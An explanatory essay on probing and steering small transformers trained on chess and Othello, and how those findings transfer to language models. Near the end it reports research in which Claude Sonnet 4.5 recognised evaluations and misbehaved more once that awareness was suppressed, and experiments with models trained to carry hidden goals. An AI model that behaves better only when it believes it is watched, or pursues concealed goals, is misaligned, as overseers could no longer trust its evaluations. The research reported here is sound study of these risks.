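The ideal prediction depends only on the position in random play, but in human games it also depends on who is playing, because a beginner and a master will choose different moves on the same board. Karvonen tested whether his networks estimate the players' strength by training a linear probe to tell whether White's Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time with the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

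Karvonen calculated the average difference between the network's activations in games by strong and weak players, and used such "skill" directions to change how well the network played. From the normal starting position, the network won 69.6% of games against Stockfish at its lowest level, and raising the estimated skill increased this only to 72.3%. When games began with 20 random moves, the network won 16.7%, but the same kind of edit raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the network predicted weak moves after the random ones because it had estimated the players' skill as low.

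Games played to win complicate tests of whether a network tracks the board. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same position but reveal different things about the players, so a good predictor of human games should sometimes make different predictions after them. Under Vafa and colleagues' compression test, that difference could count as an error. Inserting random moves into a human game changes the position and also makes the players look weaker.

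Expert games let researchers study how a network represents things that random play doesn't contain, such as strategy and skill. The rules still determine the board and the legal moves, but no one can calculate how often a strong player would choose each move, so the lowest possible loss is no longer known. Training on all legal moves instead of the recorded one, as in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, restores an exact target. But that target is the same whoever is playing, so estimating skill no longer helps the network predict it.

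## What carries over to language models

When Nanda proposed further work on Othello-GPT in 2023, he raised the objection that predicting legal Othello moves seems to have little to do with language, and answered it with an argument about research strategy. Researchers have since mixed several games in one dataset, trained language-model architectures on Othello, and compared probes on language models with what can be inferred from the text alone. Their results let us test his premises.

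### A bet on shared principles

Nanda starts from a trade-off between making a research project tractable, so that researchers make progress and notice when they are wrong, and keeping it relevant to the large models they want to understand. Small algorithmic tasks are tractable because researchers know the right answers and training tends to produce clean circuits, but they easily lose their relevance. Nanda gives the example of his own work on grokking, in which networks suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data. He thinks this work has little bearing on language models.

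Nanda sees two ways to keep a toy project relevant. Researchers can start from a specific question about language models and build a toy model that represents it well, or pick a toy model that resembles language models in general and learn as much about it as possible. Elhage and colleagues took the general approach with transformers of only one or two layers. Othello-GPT is a riskier choice because it also differs from language models in its training data. Nanda is betting that all transformers learn circuits according to some common principles, and that researchers can discover these in Othello-GPT, though he does not expect to find the same circuits in GPT-3.

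Findings from Othello-GPT may not carry over to language models because the two tasks differ in several ways. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, each either legal or illegal, whereas a sentence can continue in many more or less suitable ways. The current board holds everything about the earlier moves that matters for the next one, but no short summary does this for a text. A single world model is enough for the whole task in Othello, and the network probably has more weights than it needs, while language models always have too few. But Othello-GPT has the same architecture and training objective as a language model, and it also has to solve a problem with interacting parts in a fixed number of layers.

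Nanda took the board representation as proof that next-token training can produce a world model, but not as evidence that language models have one. The board takes up about two directions per square, or 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream. Othello-GPT can use this much of its capacity on the board because the board is useful for every prediction it makes. In a language model, a similar representation would compete for space with everything else the model represents, so he expected world models to form only where they lower the loss considerably and the network is large enough.

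A language model may also be able to use simpler methods, such as locating a chess piece by looking up its last move in the text. This does not work for the colour of an Othello disc, which can change when someone plays on the other side of the board. The availability of such a shortcut does not rule out a world model, since Karvonen's chess networks represented nearly every square correctly. But those networks were trained only on chess. Chess games are a tiny part of a language model's data, so training puts less pressure on it to devote a large share of its dimensions to them.

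After several years, researchers have only partly explained how the Othello network computes the board, although it has just eight layers and the game's rules are known exactly. The same approach is therefore unlikely to fully explain a large language model soon.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since changed its priorities. Its late-2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends settings that resemble future AI systems in important ways, and excludes toy models because researchers may study "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team says toy projects can still be excellent but need a more convincing link to a practical goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the change as a move from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems that researchers can test on current models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*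 similarly urges the field not to choose only toy problems that illustrate its methods.

This change does not refute the hypothesis that small models and language models share principles. One reason for it is that large models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising that someone is testing them, so researchers give up more by spending time on toy models. Othello is still useful where researchers need known answers, and Cao and colleagues used it in November 2026 to compare probes with sparse autoencoders. The team at Google DeepMind also lists the linear representation of the Othello board among the unexpected findings from interpretability tools.

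### Training one network on two games

A language model learns from text that follows many different rules, often without any label to say which apply. Chawla and colleagues brought Othello a step closer to this by training networks on two games at once. They combined standard Othello with three variants:

- **NoMidFlip** has the same starting board and the same test for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed run. Runs of one or two discs flip as usual. In a run of three, the middle disc keeps its colour.
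- **DelFlank** is the variant described earlier, with disappearing discs and the looser neighbour rule for legal moves. It also starts with the discs spread out.
- **Iago** has the rules of standard Othello but a scrambled vocabulary, so that the token for C3 might stand for F6.

The networks trained on two games predicted moves in both almost as well as networks trained on only one. To find out whether the networks represented the two boards the same way, Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each game and measured the cosine similarity between matching directions, such as the two for "C3 is mine". Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

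The similarity between standard Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between standard Othello and DelFlank it was only about 0.67, but edits still worked across the two games. Between standard Othello and Iago it was 0.03, the same as for random directions.

They then searched for the rotation of the 512-dimensional space that best aligned one set of directions with the other. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles within a set, so it can match two sets closely only if both have the same internal arrangement. After rotation, the similarity for Iago was 0.98. But a rotation in so many dimensions can be adjusted in many ways, and the same procedure raised the similarity of random directions to 0.68, so 0.98 should be compared with 0.68 rather than 0.03. For DelFlank, the rotated similarity was above 0.90 in most layers.

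A second experiment tested the rotation on new games. Chawla and colleagues estimated a single rotation from paired activations across all layers, gave the network a game in the standard vocabulary, and rotated its activations after one chosen layer. A correct rotation should make the network predict the corresponding moves in Iago's vocabulary. It did so almost perfectly when applied after any of the first seven layers. Without the rotation, the network scored −2.9, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uniform guessing. Rotating after the last layer worked for the first prediction but less and less well as the game went on, because after that layer the network has already computed its output and the rotation can only relabel it.

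The paper concludes that the network learns an abstract structure that does not depend on the tokens. The experiments support this for the arrangement of the directions. But since matching directions were no more similar than random ones before the rotation, the network could be computing the board twice, once per vocabulary, with circuits that have the same form. Comparing two networks trained separately, one on each vocabulary, would help show how much of the 0.98 comes from sharing a network.

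Chawla and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which Hua and colleagues wrote the same Othello games in several vocabularies. The representations lined up only if the vocabularies shared some "anchor tokens". Researchers looking for shared representations in a multilingual language model would also need matched examples to find a rotation. They would have to use translations, which match their originals only approximately, whereas every game in Iago has an exact counterpart.

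### Openings that are legal in both games

Many openings are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction then combines the legal moves of both games:

*P*(move) = *P*(standard) × *P*(move | standard) + *P*(NoMidFlip) × *P*(move | NoMidFlip).

Suppose both games are equally likely, standard Othello allows eight moves, NoMidFlip allows ten, and six moves are legal in both. Each shared move should get a probability of 0.5/8 + 0.5/10, or 11.25%. Each of the two moves legal only in standard Othello should get 6.25%, and each of the four legal only in NoMidFlip should get 5%. To predict these probabilities well, a network needs information about two boards and about which game the moves come from. One board no longer summarises the history, which removes two of the differences from language that Nanda lists.

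The network seems to use one shared representation and separate the games only where they conflict. At the last layer, the probability that a square's contents differ between the two games explained 95% of the variation in how far apart the square's directions were. The directions for empty squares were nearly identical, as expected, since both games fill a square permanently.

Chawla and colleagues traced how the network distinguishes the games. The MLP in layer 4 (layers are numbered 1 to 8) writes a signal on the squares whose contents differ between the games and almost nothing on the others. One attention head in layer 5 then passes this signal on, and that layer's MLP does so next. Switching off that head lowered the network's internal evidence for the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the layer.

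They tested the circuit by steering it on new openings that were legal in both games. Without steering, the network gave standard Othello 48% of the probability it placed on moves legal in only one game. Steering towards standard Othello raised that share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering a different head had no effect. The circuit therefore influences which rules the network applies, though the effect is much stronger towards NoMidFlip than towards standard Othello.

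Removing the circuit caused errors that an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss. The total probability of valid moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, while the probability of moves valid only in the wrong game rose roughly a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. That increase accounts for at most a third of the lost probability. The rest went to moves invalid in both games, so removing the circuit also did some general damage.

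The network trained on standard Othello and DelFlank behaved differently. DelFlank usually offers many more moves, so a sequence legal in both games is much less likely to come from it. If DelFlank offered 40 moves at each turn and standard Othello offered eight, a five-move sequence would be 3,125 times as likely under standard Othello. Among 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to still be legal in standard Othello at move 5, and only about 19 at move 10.

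On these rare sequences, a probe read the standard board from layer 5 with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering in layer 5 had essentially no effect, but steering in layer 2 made the network predict DelFlank moves and raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe to 77%. The network apparently selects standard Othello in its early layers and does not compute the DelFlank board accurately.

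These results support Nanda's expectation that a world model forms where it lowers the loss enough. The network represents a second board when both games are plausible and neglects it when the second board would almost never improve a prediction. Whether large models behave the same way is unknown. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, with one architecture, and trained each network once. Ordinary text involves many more sets of rules, they occur with very unequal frequency, and nobody has a list of them.

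### Language-model architectures trained on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models developed for language on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used two versions of each, one without language training and one already trained on text. With the full set of random games, all 14 models had an error rate below 0.1%, so learning to predict legal moves does not depend on the particular architecture of Othello-GPT.

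Training on text usually made Othello harder to learn. After training on 2,000 to 2 million random games, models that had first been trained on text had higher error rates than versions without text training in 24 of 28 comparisons. The most extreme case was Flan-T5 after 200,000 games, with 45.0% illegal moves compared with 21.2% without text training. Mistral was the main exception and did better with text training in three of four comparisons. So there is little sign that these models learned general skills from text that helped them track a board.

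The networks also had trouble with two moves in a row, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% after training on all the random games. If each move had a 0.1% chance of being illegal, the rate for two should be about 0.2%. Ordinary inaccuracy is therefore a difficult way to explain these rates, which also do not fit Othello-GPT's low error rate when it generates whole games. The two-move test may differ from the one-move test in more than length.

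Yuan and Søgaard base their main argument for a world model on what they call unsupervised grounding. They take the final-layer activations of two networks, *F*₁ and *F*₂, and look for a linear map *W* that minimizes ‖*WF*₁ − *F*₂‖. The method comes from research on aligning the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. A discriminator network learns to distinguish mapped vectors from those of *F*₂, and training adjusts *W* until the discriminator can no longer do so reliably. A further step refines the map using the best-matching pairs. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and those of *F*₂.

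This procedure never uses the contents of the board. It measures whether two networks have similar representations, and these could be similar because both networks encode the move number or which squares are occupied. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of up to 99% for unsupervised grounding, but the highest similarity in its results is 97.2%, and the lowest is 72.6%.

Similarity between two networks is weak evidence that either represents the board. BART and Mistral scored 97.2% after each was trained on 20,000 random games, yet BART's top prediction was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%. Two networks can therefore match closely while both are poor at the task that is supposed to require the board. The scores also lack a baseline for random vectors. Chawla and colleagues' baseline of 0.68 applies only to their own vectors, but it shows how much similarity an alignment procedure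 can produce by itself.

Yuan and Søgaard also show some further evidence in pictures of individual positions, where the square most similar to the network's top-ranked move is next to it on the board. This suggests that the networks learn something about the layout, as the more systematic work on Othello-GPT also found. But the study does not provide the stronger evidence for a world model that Yuan and Søgaard claim. It also tests what language-model architectures learn from Othello, so it cannot show what they learn from text.

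### Probes on language models

Garg also compared published probe scores for models trained on text with a baseline that requires no access to the network, as he had done for Othello. One of the studies he checked, by Gurnee and Tegmark, gave Llama-2 the names of things and used linear probes to predict their locations or dates from the model's activations. Garg's baseline used only the spelling of each name, split into sequences of two to four characters. For example, a name that contains "Brooklyn" indicates roughly where the place is.

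The scores below are *R*², the share of variation the prediction explains. The last column gives the fraction of the gap between the floor and a perfect score that the probe on the larger model closes.

| What the probe predicts | Spelling alone | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Gap recovered (70B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
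| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

For New York, a baseline using only the spelling of place names scores higher than the probe on the smaller model and about the same as the probe on the larger one. The baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models may form a spatial model of the city, but a larger model might instead make better use of borough names and street numbers. For the world and US, spelling explains much less of the score, so those probes find information that the names don't supply.

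Garg also checked a study by Chen and colleagues, who trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversation reached 92% to 98%, and every probe score lay within the classifier's confidence interval. The cues were in the users' messages, which is unsurprising because language models had written the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes.

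These conversations cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its users, because a probe can add almost nothing to what the wording already reveals. Chen and colleagues also used a second set of probes to steer the model. Such interventions can provide separate evidence, which a comparison of accuracies does not address.

Probes for whether a statement is true did better in some of Garg's tests. Those that Marks and Tegmark had trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons was at chance. But probes trained only on statements that one number is larger than another did poorly on statements that one number is smaller than another, with 7% accuracy on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on a 70-billion-parameter one. An accuracy of 7% means that the probe still separated most true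 statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed.

Garg found that some language-model probes clearly beat their floors, while the linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT fell below its floor. Game probes therefore do not always do better against their floors than language probes do. The floors for text are only estimates, because a better classifier might find cues that Garg's missed.

### Practices that transfer and findings that may not

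Comparing a probe with a baseline is as useful for language models as for Othello, and Garg's method requires only the inputs, labels and data splits of a published study. Simple probes have also proved useful beyond games. Nanda was surprised in 2023 by how well they worked on Othello-GPT, and in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

Adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations also works in language models. Google DeepMind's team describes Anthropic's tests of its 2025 language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment rate was 0%, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

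Editing Claude's representation of whether a situation is real uses the same arithmetic as turning an Othello disc from "theirs" to "mine", but the result is harder to verify. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal after an edit. Nobody knows how often Claude would have misbehaved if it had truly believed the situation was real, so researchers have to rule out side effects of the edit in other ways.

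Comparisons of probes with sparse autoencoders have had similar results in Othello and in language models. In Othello, probes recovered the board better than autoencoders did. In language models, Google DeepMind's team found that classifiers built on autoencoder features mostly did not generalise better to new kinds of text, contrary to its expectations. The team now considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers a purpose-made dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. The earlier Othello result is consistent with this conclusion, but one agreement is not enough to show that rankings of tools on Othello generally hold for language models.

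The Othello model represents pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. If a linear probe fails on a language model, that model may likewise represent the property relative to something else, such as the current speaker instead of a named person. Researchers can try other labels before they conclude that the representation is nonlinear or absent, but the Othello result doesn't show which labels a language model uses.

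Many specific results have no known counterpart in language models. These include a nearly complete representation of the hidden state, the large share of dimensions devoted to it, and neurons that each respond to a few squares along one line. The layers at which edits work may also be specific to these small networks. Even between two pairs of games, the effective layer for steering changed from layer 5 to layer 2 or 3.

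### Between Othello and ordinary text

Researchers can make the data more realistic in stages, but at each stage they lose something they could check before. With mixed games, they can still calculate both boards and the ideal prediction, but a sequence no longer has a single correct board. With games between people, they can still calculate the exact board but not the ideal prediction, as the championship data showed.

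Text sampled from natural word-pair statistics, like the sequences Aoyama and colleagues used to study induction heads, has the vocabulary and word frequencies of English. If each word depends only on the one before it, the ideal prediction can still be calculated exactly. But a table of next-word probabilities for 10,000 words has 100 million entries, too many to read through, compared with 3,600 for Othello. The text also has no hidden state behind it, so researchers cannot use it to test for a world model.

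Researchers can instead keep natural-looking text and control one fact about it. Chen and colleagues, for example, know the attribute assigned to each user in their conversations, but they can only estimate how much the wording reveals about it. Researchers can also control one fact about the network. In an experiment that Google DeepMind's team cites, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

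| Data or model | What researchers know exactly | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| One game, random play | Board, legal moves, ideal prediction | Behaviour under competing rules |
| Two games, random play | Both boards, probability of each game, ideal prediction | Behaviour when the rules are numerous or unlisted |
| Games between people | Board and legal moves | Distance from the lowest possible loss |
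| Text from word-pair statistics | Probability of each next word | Tracking of a hidden state, as there is none |
| Conversations with assigned user attributes | The assigned attributes | Exactly how much the wording reveals |
| Language model with an implanted goal | The goal that training was meant to produce | Whether an account of the rest of the network is correct |

The hidden-goal experiment keeps some of Othello's main advantage, which is that researchers know the answer, while using a network that can read and write ordinary text. Google DeepMind's team uses such models to test whether tools can uncover a goal, but it does not count them among its robustly useful settings either. A goal that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, so a tool that finds the first may miss the second.
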